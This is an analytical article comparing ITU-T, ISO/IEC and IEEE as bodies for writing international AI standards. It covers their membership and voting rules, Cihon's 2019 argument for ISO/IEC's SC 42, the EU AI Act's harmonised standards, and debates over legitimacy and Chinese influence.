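# Which international bodies should set AI standards? The arguments over ITU, ISO/IEC and IEEE

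## What are ITU, ISO/IEC and IEEE, and who decides in each?

Three sets of organisations lead the writing of international technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) do their AI work jointly. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association. Scholars and think tanks disagree about which of them should lead, and about whether any of them can write safety standards for the most advanced AI models.

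A standard is a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that sets rules or guidelines for repeated use. This is close to ISO and IEC's own definition. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi prefer it to wider definitions that also include the rules of business consortia and open-source communities, because those cover too many kinds of document to analyse together.

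Under the current ISO and IEC rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026), a draft has consensus when no important interest group keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance and the drafters have tried to reconcile the arguments. Unanimity isn't necessary. A group that still objects has a right to a hearing and can appeal, but it has no veto.

Standards are voluntary, but they become binding on firms when a law refers to them or a contract requires them. Customers can have much the same effect by insisting on certification, a check, usually by a third party, that an organisation or product meets a standard. Roberts and Ziosi think customer pressure may be weaker for AI than in some other industries, because firms sell general-purpose models in so many sectors that no single buyer has much leverage.

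### ITU-T

ITU-T is the part of ITU that writes standards, which it calls Recommendations. Its two main classes of member are Member States, which are governments, and Sector Members, which are mostly companies, along with research and industry organisations. Under the rules of procedure in ITU (2022), either can propose a new topic for study, but normally at least four members have to commit to helping, for instance by supplying an editor or hosting a meeting. The Recommendations are then written by study groups, which are committees that include both government delegates and company engineers. Every four years an assembly of the membership decides which study groups exist and what they work on.

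Companies can therefore start work, draft text and object to it, but they have less influence over final approval. If a Recommendation has policy or regulatory implications, ITU consults only governments, and only government delegations decide. On technical subjects, companies can still comment and object, but if the objections persist, the outcome depends on how many Member States are opposed.

Contributions from governments and fees from Sector Members pay for the work, within spending limits that governments set at ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference.

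### ISO and IEC

Each country also has one vote in ISO and IEC, but its national standards body casts it. The United States is represented by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, and the United Kingdom by BSI. Kerry (2024) notes in the Brookings Institution report *Small Yards, Big Tents* that some national bodies are part of government and others are independent, so "one country, one vote" doesn't always mean that a government is voting.

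ISO and IEC develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). They created it in 2017, and ANSI runs its secretariat, according to ISO. National bodies can join as participating members (P-members), which must vote and contribute, or as observing members (O-members), which receive documents and can comment. ISO counted 31 P-members and 16 O-members as of December 2020.

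Any national body, the secretariat or another committee can propose most new standards. Some outside organisations with "liaison" status can also propose work and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote. SC 42's liaisons of this kind include ITU, IEEE, the European Commission and Consumers International.

Working groups of experts write the drafts. P-members appoint most of these experts, who then act in a personal capacity. For example, if ANSI appoints an engineer from a software company, she can argue for whatever text she thinks best, but ANSI casts the American vote when the draft goes to a ballot.

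National bodies' dues cover most of the cost of the central offices in Geneva. National bodies also cover their own costs, and someone, often an employer, pays for the experts' time and travel. Kerry adds that most standards bodies depend on membership and document licensing for revenue, which is why readers usually have to buy a finished standard.

### IEEE

IEEE has no national seats. The *Standards Board Bylaws* of its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), set out two ways to run a project. In the individual method, people take part based on their own qualifications and experience. In the entity method, the participants are organisations, which can tell their representatives how to vote. A government agency can join an entity project, where it has one vote, like a company or university.

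A project starts when a standards committee, usually part of an IEEE technical society, sends a request to the IEEE SA Standards Board. Approval lasts four years. A working group then writes the draft. Ordinary participants can join the working group of an individual project without paying a membership fee, but an organisation must be a member of IEEE SA to vote in an entity project.

A separate balloting group votes on the finished draft. Anyone with an interest in the subject can join if they belong to IEEE SA or pay a fee for that ballot. Since this would let a large company pack the group with its own people, IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* caps each category of interest, such as producers or users, at one-third of the group. Participants must also disclose their employer and anyone else who pays for their participation. If the Standards Board finds that one party dominates,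 the default remedy is to merge the votes of everyone affiliated with that party into one.

The money comes from membership fees, ballot fees and sales of standards. Working groups can also charge meeting fees, and industry can sponsor meetings.

### One draft's route through SC 42

Suppose BSI wants an international standard on how to test customer-service chatbots. It submits a proposal with at least an outline of the text and nominates a project leader. SC 42's P-members normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting have to approve. At least five of the approving members also have to nominate experts to do the work, so that the committee doesn't accept a project without people to write it.

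A working group then writes a draft and revises it until its experts reach consensus. The text goes to all of SC 42 as a committee draft, with 8 to 16 weeks for comments. The chair judges whether the P-members have reached consensus and, if in doubt, can use a two-thirds vote. If there is no consensus, another draft follows. The chair can skip the committee draft stage when the experts already agree.

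The enquiry draft comes next. Every national body, including those that never joined SC 42, has 12 weeks to vote on it. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If it passes but needs technical changes, it usually goes to a final draft and a six-week vote. ISO and IEC then publish the text without further technical changes.

On the full route, the comment and voting periods that follow acceptance of the proposal add up to at least 26 weeks. The rest of the time goes to writing, meetings and replies to comments, and the committee must respond to every comment. A project that took 18 months would be fast. ISO or IEC automatically cancels a project that doesn't reach the final approval stage within 36 months, unless the committee has obtained a single extension of up to 12 months.

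### The same vote under three sets of rules

In ISO and IEC, a draft must pass two tests at both the enquiry and the final ballot. At least two-thirds of the P-members' votes must be in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes, from P-members or anyone else, can be negative. If 30 P-members and no one else vote, with 21 in favour and 9 against, the draft passes the first test with 70% support but fails the second because 30% of the votes are negative.

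So when only P-members vote, a draft needs three-quarters of the votes to pass. Votes from outside the committee can change the result. If six more countries, none of them P-members, had voted in favour, 9 of the 36 votes would have been negative, exactly a quarter, and the draft would have passed. ISO and IEC also don't count negative votes that come without technical reasons. If two of the nine had been excluded for this reason, the vote would have been 21 to 7, also a quarter against, and the draft would have passed.

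IEEE would also reject the original 21 to 9 vote, because it requires 75% approval and the draft has 70%. As in ISO and IEC, negative votes without comments are left out of the approval calculation, so the draft would again meet the threshold if two objectors gave no comments. IEEE also requires 75% of the balloting group to return a ballot, and it treats the process as invalid if 30% or more of the returned ballots are abstentions. After meeting these requirements, a draft still needs the votes of 75% of the Standards Board members present.

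ITU-T is harder to compare, because it mostly tries to avoid counting votes. For subjects with policy or regulatory implications it uses the "traditional" process. ITU first asks governments whether a study group may consider the draft for approval, and at least 70% of the replies have to be favourable. Twenty-one out of 30 is exactly 70%, so our draft would pass this step. At the meeting, however, opposition from any one government delegation present is enough to stop the draft, and ours has nine objectors. These rules are still in force, since ITU's *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2024) carry the 2022 text.

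Technical subjects normally follow the "alternative" process, which appears in ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023) and is unmodified in the current edition (ITU, 2024). Once a study group considers a draft mature, members have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises anything beyond typing errors, the draft becomes a Recommendation without a vote. Otherwise the drafters try to resolve the comments, and a draft that remains contentious goes to a study group meeting. The group seeks unopposed agreement but can approve the text over the opposition of one Member State, so the draft would fail if the nine votes against came from nine governments at the meeting.

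So the draft fails in all three bodies, but by very different margins. In ISO/IEC or IEEE, the drafters could revise the text and would need to persuade only two of the nine objectors to switch. In ITU-T, all nine governments would have to stop opposing the draft under the traditional process, and eight of them under the alternative one.

| | ITU-T | ISO/IEC (SC 42) | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments; companies and others as Sector Members | National standards bodies | Individuals and organisations |
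| Who drafts | Study groups | Working groups of appointed experts | Working groups |
| Who has the final say | Member States, if objections persist | National standards bodies, one vote per country | Balloting group, then the Standards Board |
| Approval rule | No opposing state (traditional); at most one at a meeting (alternative) | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour and at most one-quarter of all votes against | 75% in favour, with 75% of ballots returned and under 30% abstaining |
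| Switches needed to rescue a 21–9 draft | 9 or 8 governments must drop their opposition | 2 | 2 |

### What each body has published on AI

SC 42 had published 6 standards by December 2020. Kerry counted 17 standards and reports in March 2024, with 27 more in progress. ISO's page for the committee now lists 59 standards as contributing to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which suggests how much the programme has grown, though it isn't an exact count of published documents. The best known is probably ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI work and doesn't test any particular model. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, heard that companies were beginning to use it, but that low adoption was the norm for international AI standards. No public dataset shows who has adopted which standards, so the number of documents is a poor guide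 to their influence.

By Kerry's count, IEEE had developed about 20 standards on AI and machine learning by March 2024. IEEE 7003-2024 provides processes and methods for addressing bias in algorithmic systems. The P3419 project is meant to set criteria for evaluating large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

Roberts and Ziosi describe ITU-T's AI standards as mostly concerned with the use of AI in networks, but ITU-T's recent work goes well beyond that. Recommendation F.748.44 is a benchmark for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. It covers abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, as well as reliability and robustness, using both automated and manual evaluation. Approval under the alternative process can be fast. According to the approval record in ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), the study group declared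 the draft mature on 24 January 2025, and it became a Recommendation 51 days later, on 16 March. Those 51 days don't include drafting, so they aren't comparable with the 36 months that SC 42 allows.

The AI Standards Hub's entry *ITU-T F.748.38 (06/2024)* also lists F.748.46, which is from the same month and covers evaluating AI agents. F.748.77, a more general framework for assessing foundation models, followed in December 2025. ITU names SC 42 and an IEEE committee as liaisons for that work.

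## Why did Peter Cihon's 2019 report favour ISO/IEC?

Peter Cihon made an early and detailed case for ISO/IEC in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. He urged AI researchers to work through the existing standards bodies, particularly SC 42.

Cihon began with competition between countries. Governments that want to attract AI companies may regulate them lightly, which could set off a race to the bottom. He conceded that such races are rare in practice, because policy and investment change slowly, but he thought the stakes in AI made this inertia less likely to hold. He was concerned about harms ranging from biased systems to threats to human survival. If one country can undercut another's rules, at least some of the rules have to be international.

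Cihon thought a specialised agency, like the one for nuclear energy, might suit AI well, but he left its design to others. Outsiders who want to change international rules tend to get further by working with states inside existing structures, and a future agency could take over AI standards later.

Cihon argued that people accept standards as legitimate because they reflect expert opinion. Standards committees have long practice in settling disagreements on technical grounds. He also thought standards could help rivals trust each other, because a lab that publicly commits to a standard reveals something about its practices without having to publish its research.

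Finally, governments and customers can make firms follow international standards. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), requires governments to use international standards where these exist and are effective and appropriate. National laws also refer to standards. Nuclear regulators, for example, cite an IEC standard for reactor control systems. The US Department of Defense writes standards into software contracts, and multinationals demand them from suppliers. Once one large market makes a standard compulsory, multinationals have a reason to lobby for the same rule elsewhere, so that local competitors don't get an advantage. DuPont did this after the United States regulated ozone-depleting chemicals.

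### Which standards spread without a push?

Cihon sorted standards by whether firms have their own reasons to follow them and whether the standards cover a product or the way an organisation works.

| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wi-Fi protocols (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management (ISO 9001) |
| Enforced | CE marking for products sold in the European Economic Area | Environmental management (ISO 14001) |

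Nobody has to enforce Wi-Fi standards, because a company that ignored them would make laptops that couldn't connect to routers. ISO 9001 is similar, since firms adopt it to win contracts and fit into international supply chains. But a polluter saves money by ignoring an environmental standard while its neighbours suffer the pollution, so someone has to check compliance. National regulators punish violations of CE marking rules, and third-party auditors certify compliance with ISO 14001.

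Etienne Chaponniere, a vice president of technical standards at the chipmaker Qualcomm, drew a similar contrast on a panel at an AI summit in India, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). He said that a telecoms company can't ship a product that doesn't comply with the standards, whereas AI safety standards tend to arrive after the products.

Safety rules for basic research belong in the bottom right of the table and have little connection to any sale. Someone who buys a chatbot can ask for evidence that it's secure, but has little reason to ask how the lab ran an experiment two years earlier on a model it never released. If the lab slows down to take precautions, its competitors gain. Cihon concluded that such a standard was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort from the AI community.

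Cihon's main evidence that standards can spread worldwide came from ISO's 2017 survey. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, had nearly 40,000 certifications in 159 countries, and ISO 14001 had over 360,000 in 171 countries. The ISO 14001 figure is more relevant. Cihon classed ISO/IEC 27001 as a network standard, so its success mostly shows that firms adopt practices that help them compete. ISO 14001 limits harm to others, and firms still paid for it, sometimes more than $100,000 per facility, in return for a better reputation with environmental regulators.

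Both numbers are now much higher. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 676,232 certificates for ISO 14001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. But it's hard to tell how much of this growth is real, because in the same survey certificates for ISO 9001 went from 837,978 to 1,474,118 in a single year, which looks more like a change in reporting than an actual increase.

ISO 14001 clearly hadn't solved the larger environmental problems, and Cihon thought this should temper expectations for AI standards. Its notable success was with middle-tier firms that don't compete on being green. An AI equivalent might likewise improve practice at ordinary companies, but it wouldn't help much if most of the danger comes from a few frontier labs.

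### Why SC 42 ahead of IEEE and the ITU?

Cihon preferred SC 42 because he expected its standards to be easier to enforce, even though IEEE's work was further along. In early 2019 he described SC 42's work as preliminary, while IEEE had projects on transparency and fail-safe design that he thought could matter for more advanced systems.

IEEE did not declare until 2017 that it followed the WTO's principles for international standards, and nobody had tested whether the WTO's trade agreement covered its work. Cihon found governments that made ISO standards compulsory, but none that did so for IEEE standards. ISO also had experience with enforced standards, which IEEE lacked. States had more influence in ISO/IEC, which he thought had made enforced standards more effective in the past. He saw little difference between ISO/IEC and IEEE on procurement and market demand.

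These are reasonable grounds for a forecast, but they're mostly about what ISO/IEC could do. Cihon also charted the AI projects under way in January 2019, and every project he classed as enforced belonged to IEEE. SC 42's entries in the chart covered terminology and a general framework for machine learning.

Cihon set the ITU aside because its scope had historically been narrower. At the time, its AI work included a group on machine learning in networks and another on health. ITU-T has since published benchmarks for foundation models, so this reason is now much weaker.

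There is also a tension in Cihon's argument, since he praised standards bodies for giving experts the lead but counted state influence as a point in ISO/IEC's favour. The two fit together if experts write the standard and governments decide whether to make it binding, which is probably what he had in mind. But then the advantage is that governments are willing to adopt the standard, and their influence over the drafting is at best a means to that. If more state influence were always better, the ITU would be the clear choice. There must be some middle amount that commits governments without letting them override the experts, and Cihon didn't explain how to find it.

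Cihon did see that the balance could shift. Three months later, in *AI & Global Governance*, written for the United Nations University, Cihon (2019) described how China and the United States had both sought to lead SC 42. They settled on an American secretariat, a chair who was a US employee of the Chinese company Huawei, and a first meeting in Beijing. He warned that further politicisation would make standards harder to use as a tool of governance.

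The bigger problem with the trade-law argument is that the WTO agreement covers only products and the processes related to them. Cihon himself said this excludes standards for fundamental AI research, the ones he thought the market wouldn't supply. Scholars also disagreed about whether the agreement covers purely digital goods. Governments can depart from an international standard over urgent problems of safety, health, environmental protection or national security, as long as they notify the WTO and justify the decision. A serious AI rule could easily qualify on one of those grounds. The agreement also doesn't oblige anyone to regulate at all.

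Governments also rarely go to court over it. Cihon cited WTO figures from 2015 showing about 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns and 6 disputes. So trade law may give ISO/IEC an edge over IEEE for, say, a standard on testing AI in medical devices. It helps neither body with safety practices inside a research lab, where the comparison has to rest on national law and pressure from customers.

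### Two prototypes, and a way in from outside

Cihon sketched two standards that he wanted AI researchers to work on. One was a safety process in which researchers would record, before starting a project, a precise specification of the system, the measures they had taken to make it robust, and their methods for checking that it behaves as intended. A developer could build this checklist into the software so that it appears before anyone can train a model.

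A more developed version would define categories of risk and set precautions for each. Outside certifiers would check compliance, perhaps by monitoring in real time how much computing hardware researchers use. Cihon accepted that the safety practices of 2019 were tentative and incomplete, but he thought even these would be an improvement because numerous labs had advanced ambitions and no focus on safety.

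His other prototype was a common way to measure what AI systems can do. Safety rules could include it as a way to judge how dangerous a system is, and governments could base agreements on it, much as ISO's methods for measuring greenhouse gas emissions support the Paris climate agreement. Researchers already had benchmarks for particular tasks, and one called GLUE combined nine language tasks in a single test. But a general measure of capability would first require more fundamental research.

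Either standard could start outside SC 42. Under the Publicly Available Specification (PAS) route, an organisation applies to JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, to become a submitter. It can then submit a specification it has already written, and the national bodies vote on it. By 2019 they had approved over one hundred standards this way. Cihon suggested that the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by leading AI firms, could become a submitter. People close to the research would then write the draft, and if approved, it would still have the reach of an ISO/IEC standard.

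Companies have moved their own formats into ISO before, including Adobe with PDF and Microsoft with Open XML. Microsoft placed its experts on several national committees, which then influenced the discussion at ISO. Cihon took this as a sign that one motivated company can achieve a lot, but it also suggests that one company can heavily influence an "expert consensus". A lab that submitted its own safety practices would have an interest in keeping them easy to meet.

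### Did the laboratories join?

When Cihon wrote, most of the leading AI labs were absent from standards work. Of these labs, only Google and Microsoft took part in the American committee that feeds into SC 42, and none took part in the British one. Very few people from the labs volunteered for IEEE's working groups on AI.

By 2026 the labs were paying much more attention to standards than in 2019. OpenAI had an AI Standards Lead, Esther Tetruashvily, who spoke on the same panel as Chaponniere. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind admitted there that the company had "not invested heavily" in standards before, but said they were now an utmost priority. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, which works with many leading developers, wanted the industry's best practices to become formal standards. None of this shows how many experts the labs send to SC 42 or what those experts contribute.

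Barnhart explained the change by saying that regulators had referred to standards that didn't exist yet, and that DeepMind needed those standards to comply. Cihon's typology would predict this, since the demand came from outside the firms. Her explanation is less encouraging for his hope that researchers would take the lead.

### Who uses ISO/IEC 42001?

ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, is the obvious SC 42 standard to compare with ISO 14001. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* lists Anthropic as certified in January 2025, followed by the software company UiPath and Changi Airport. KPMG Canada (2026) announced its certification in August 2026 and said the experience would help it advise clients. ISO/IEC (2025) did not publish specific requirements for the bodies that audit AI management systems until July 2025, six months after Anthropic's certification.

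These examples show that a frontier lab and some large firms think the certificate is worth having, but not how common it is. GlobalSTD's summary of the 2024 survey covers 16 standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. KPMG also seems to be trying to reassure customers, the usual motive for ISO 9001, more than accepting a burden to protect outsiders. If that's typical, even wide adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 would be weak evidence about whether firms would adopt a safety standard.

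### The EU chose its own standards

The European Union's AI Act is the biggest test so far of Cihon's idea that law would put international standards into practice. It regulates high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and leaves much of the technical detail to "harmonised" standards. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it assesses each finished standard before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is cited, a firm that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

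The Commission asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. In June 2026 Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, pointed out that international agreements give ISO and IEC priority in developing harmonised standards. The European committee adopts some ISO/IEC texts, but it wrote its own standard for quality management even though ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the European standard as a route to showing compliance with Article 17 of the Act, which sets requirements for providers of high-risk systems. ISO/IEC 42001 is a general guide to managing AI and wasn't designed for that purpose. The WTO agreement allows this choice because it calls for international standards only where they are appropriate.

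The work has also been slow. The Commission made its request in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. They then took what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional and temporary measure, which lets a draft that does well in the enquiry skip the formal vote and defers the comments to the next version.

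CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). As of that month the other standards were still in development. EN 18286 took just over three years from the Commission's request. That was within the four years Cihon had estimated as the normal maximum, but still too slow for the law's timetable. Partly because the standards weren't ready, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

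The European process has also faced the problem Cihon raised about experts and states. Hennessy and Mügge found that the EU had intervened in the drafting discussions to an exceptional degree, especially on fundamental rights. The Commission describes a smaller role, in which seven officials, registered as observers and counsellors, advise on the law without voting or drafting.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the committee. It had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed on 27 November. Cihon's case depends on people accepting rules because experts agreed on them, which is harder to expect when people can't find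 out who the experts work for.

The Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier labs build, by October 2026. It directs developers instead to a Code of Practice, which doesn't carry the same presumption of compliance.

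## Who has the better claim to legitimacy and expertise?

People may accept a standards body's rules because they or their representatives had a say in them, or because the body decides fairly and openly. They also often accept rules they had no part in writing if the rules work. Cihon's case for ISO/IEC was mostly about results, because he expected governments and customers to put its standards into practice. The case for a UN role starts with participation.

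A standards body can have more expertise than legitimacy, or the reverse. For example, ten excellent engineers might write a good test for medical chatbots, but a health ministry in Malawi could still fairly ask who chose them and whether the test works in Chichewa.

### The case for the ITU

If participation means governments, the ITU clearly has the most. It has 194 member states, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. ISO has 170 national bodies, according to *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), but SC 42 has members from only 59 countries. The paper points out that this is still more than the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Even so, roughly 135 ITU members have no seat on the subcommittee. Those with a national body in ISO can vote on a draft at the enquiry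 stage, but by then others have written most of it.

The gap is wider outside the standards bodies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, and a draft of its final report examined seven major international AI governance instruments from outside the UN. *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (Kerry, 2024) recounts that the G7 countries were party to all seven and 118 countries were party to none. Kerry thinks it makes sense for the countries where AI is most advanced to move first, and he adds, correctly, that Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, among others, have joined at least some international efforts. But signing a summit declaration doesn't give a country a vote on a standard.

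The ITU's approval rules strengthen its case, because Malawi can block a draft with regulatory implications as easily as the United States can. This matters more if treaties are out of reach. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said at its July summit in Geneva that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current climate, which leaves national rules and company policies that reach users everywhere (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). If Lamanauskas is right, standards are one of the few ways a country without an AI industry can influence the rules its people live under.

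The ITU also has technical expertise, though much of it is in communications. In ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the Secretary-General counts over 470 AI standards and related publications, either finished or in development. A year earlier, Kerry and colleagues cited a figure from the UK's AI Standards Hub of 254 AI standards from all bodies together, with SC 42 the largest source at 29. Growth can't explain a gap that large, so the two counts probably use different definitions of "AI". The ITU's AI work includes image compression and mobile network management, but also the security and identity of AI agents, which is closer to what people worry about in advanced systems.

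Membership in a standards body doesn't guarantee influence over its work, however. The ITU's Geneva events in 2026 drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), but attendance doesn't show who can draft standards. A better indicator is how many people from poorer countries can do the technical work. One ITU project in the Asia-Pacific region trained 253 people from 16 member states in AI technology and standards in 2025. The training is useful, but its reach is small compared with the roughly 135 countries that have no seat on SC 42.

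### What did the ITU's members decide in 2026?

The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference, which sets the organization's priorities every four years, ended in Doha on 27 November 2026. CircleID reported that 179 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. They agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI and to help developing countries build the skills to benefit from it. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that they also agreed to support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient communications technology. The ITU can therefore continue its work on AI standards, but the agreement falls some way short of a mandate to lead on AI safety.

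The ITU's AI work rests on Resolution 214, which its members adopted in 2022 after proposals from the United States, Canada and European countries. USCIB, an American business group, feared at the time that ITU policies on AI could stifle innovation, and it supported a resolution about how AI could make telecommunications more efficient and widen access to them. For the 2026 conference, the US government proposed much tighter limits. It wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" in the resolution with "super intelligence" and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, a commentary by Anthony Rutkowski, contrasts this with five more modest proposals, including one from the African Telecommunication Union and a joint one from China, India and Viet Nam.

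The ITU's announced priorities don't show how much of the American wording survived. The provisional Final Acts should show this, but CircleID found that only authorised users can access them. That restriction is awkward for the ITU because its best argument is that it represents everyone.

The dispute also shows a drawback of relying on governments. Universal membership gives the ITU its claim to speak for poorer countries, but it also means the ITU can do little on AI that its most powerful members oppose. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, told the Geneva summit that agreement among 193 countries was "almost impossible". ISO and IEC face a similar problem. Philippe Metzger, the IEC's secretary-general, told Stokel-Walker that consensus had become much harder to reach in a more fragmented world.

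### Should adoption be the test?

In his March 2024 report, Kerry judges a standard mainly by whether the market adopts it. In his account, experts in the technology write the text, committees remove weak proposals, and companies ignore any bad standard that still gets through. He made ISO/IEC a key focus for international cooperation because it is internationally recognized and because its standards might be used to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The second reason looks weaker now that CEN and CENELEC have written their own standard for quality management. He also wanted governments to take account of IEEE and of industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.

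Past adoption doesn't distinguish the three bodies very well. The phones that Kerry uses as an example rely on IEEE's Wi-Fi standard and play video using standards that ISO/IEC and the ITU both publish. For AI, there is no public adoption data to compare.

A bigger problem is that adoption is a good test only for some standards. If companies refuse to use a Wi-Fi standard, it has failed. But what Cihon called an enforced standard costs companies money to protect other people, so they might avoid a good one and adopt a weak one. Suppose one AI safety standard requires months of outside testing and another requires a signed policy document. More companies would probably adopt the second, regardless of which one made people safer. Judging an enforced standard by its results would require evidence that it reduces harm.

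Kerry also cites a poll from a roundtable of his own forum, in which more than 40% of participants chose international AI standards, from six options, as the top priority for cooperation. Brookings runs the forum with a European think tank, and it brings together outside experts and officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The poll does not show whether a group including officials from Kenya and Bangladesh would have given the same answer. Participants were also not asked which body should write the standards.

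### How far should governments steer?

Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, directs his main warning at governments, including his own. When the Trump administration restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei, it issued a temporary licence that let American firms keep working with Huawei on 5G in certain standards bodies. Firms inferred that they might need permission to take part in other bodies. Kerry argues that this deterred Americans from standards work while doing little to Huawei. He also criticises the European Commission's plan to stop non-European actors from voting on harmonised standards, since in AI this could exclude the companies with the most technical knowledge.

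He would have governments pay for research, help more people take part and set the social goals, while standards bodies work out how to measure progress towards those goals. For example, a law can forbid discrimination in hiring, and a standards committee can specify how to test a hiring system for it.

That division of labour is sensible, but the committee's technical work still involves value judgements. It has to choose which groups to compare and how large a gap counts as a failure. An engineer can explain what follows from each choice, but she isn't trained to decide how much unfairness a society should tolerate. Kerry himself calls AI standards "socio-technical" and wants standards bodies to become stewards of the public interest. The more they take on that role, the harder it is to justify their authority by technical expertise alone, and the stronger the case for involving governments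 and the people affected.

### A catalogue or a judge?

The UN advisory body's leaked draft, which Kerry criticised in August 2024, proposed an exchange that would collect information about AI standards, evaluate them and identify where new ones were needed. Kerry objected to the UN evaluating standards. A fairly small group of experts holds most of the knowledge about AI, and he doubted that an organisation of 193 countries with very different interests could be quick or flexible enough. He wanted the UN to concentrate on spreading access to AI and the skills to use it, where he thought its broad membership was a decisive advantage.

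He is probably right that a committee of states would be bad at grading technical documents, but somebody should grade them. Standards bodies are poorly placed to judge their own work, and a regulator with three staff needs to know which standards are good without waiting years for the market to decide. An independent panel of scientists could grade the standards without the UN's member states voting on the result.

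The Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, called on standards bodies to collaborate on AI standards that uphold safety and human rights. Kerry and colleagues read this as side-stepping the proposal for a UN coordinating body. Member states did not create that body, but a shared database did emerge. By March 2026, the ITU reported that the database listed over 800 standards and technical publications from ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE.

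The same report describes other joint work, including a yearly AI standards summit, which adopted a "Seoul Statement" in December 2025, and two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes. The three sets of bodies often work together, although the think-tank debate can make them look like rivals for a single job.

### Does anyone need to be in charge?

Kerry and colleagues compare AI governance to the internet, which several loosely connected organisations run without a central authority. In such a network, different groups can try different approaches, and work can continue elsewhere if one part fails or gets stuck. They admit that the internet is also a warning, because engineers had to add security and privacy later. They have moved somewhat closer to the UN's defenders on participation, and think AI standards need wider access for governments, companies and civil society, especially from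 low- and middle-income countries, to strengthen their legitimacy.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reaches a similar view but discusses the drawbacks more. A regime complex is a set of overlapping international arrangements, none of which has authority over the others. The paper gives three reasons why this suits AI. Different institutions can work on different problems at once. Membership can vary by issue, with some issues open to everyone and others left to a small group that can act quickly. And countries can make progress without waiting for treaties.

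The drawbacks are gaps, duplication and "forum shopping", where a country or company that dislikes one institution turns to another. For example, a developer whose lenient test fails in SC 42 could propose it in ITU-T and, if it was approved, advertise that its model meets an international standard. Buyers might not know the difference. The paper's remedy for incoherence is for countries to agree on shared principles early. A catalogue of 800 documents doesn't create that agreement, and it could even make forum shopping easier by presenting them all side by side.

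### Can China bend these bodies?

Western governments worry that China steers standards towards its own interests, but Kerry doubts that it has much success. People who work in standards told him that Chinese experts often contribute constructively, for instance in 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards. Some Chinese proposals are poor, partly because the government has rewarded people for submitting them, but committees tend to reject these. He also cites Matt Sheehan's study of responses to a US government request for comments, which found that most industry respondents didn't think China was manipulating or breaking the rules. A US telecommunications advisory committee found no empirical evidence that any government had comprehensively captured the process.

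This is decent evidence against cheating, although many of the witnesses are companies with a stake in the current system, and much of their experience comes from telecoms. But a country can gain influence without cheating by sending more people, preparing better and volunteering for the jobs others don't want.

This seems to be what is happening at the ITU. Stokel-Walker reports that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the effort to turn F.748.44, the ITU's benchmark for foundation models, into a testing system for worldwide use. Chinese participants also lead a new ITU group on embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems with a physical form. Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American chipmaker Broadcom and chairs the ITU's cybersecurity study group, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He said his Chinese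 colleagues "have planned it, they have organized themselves."

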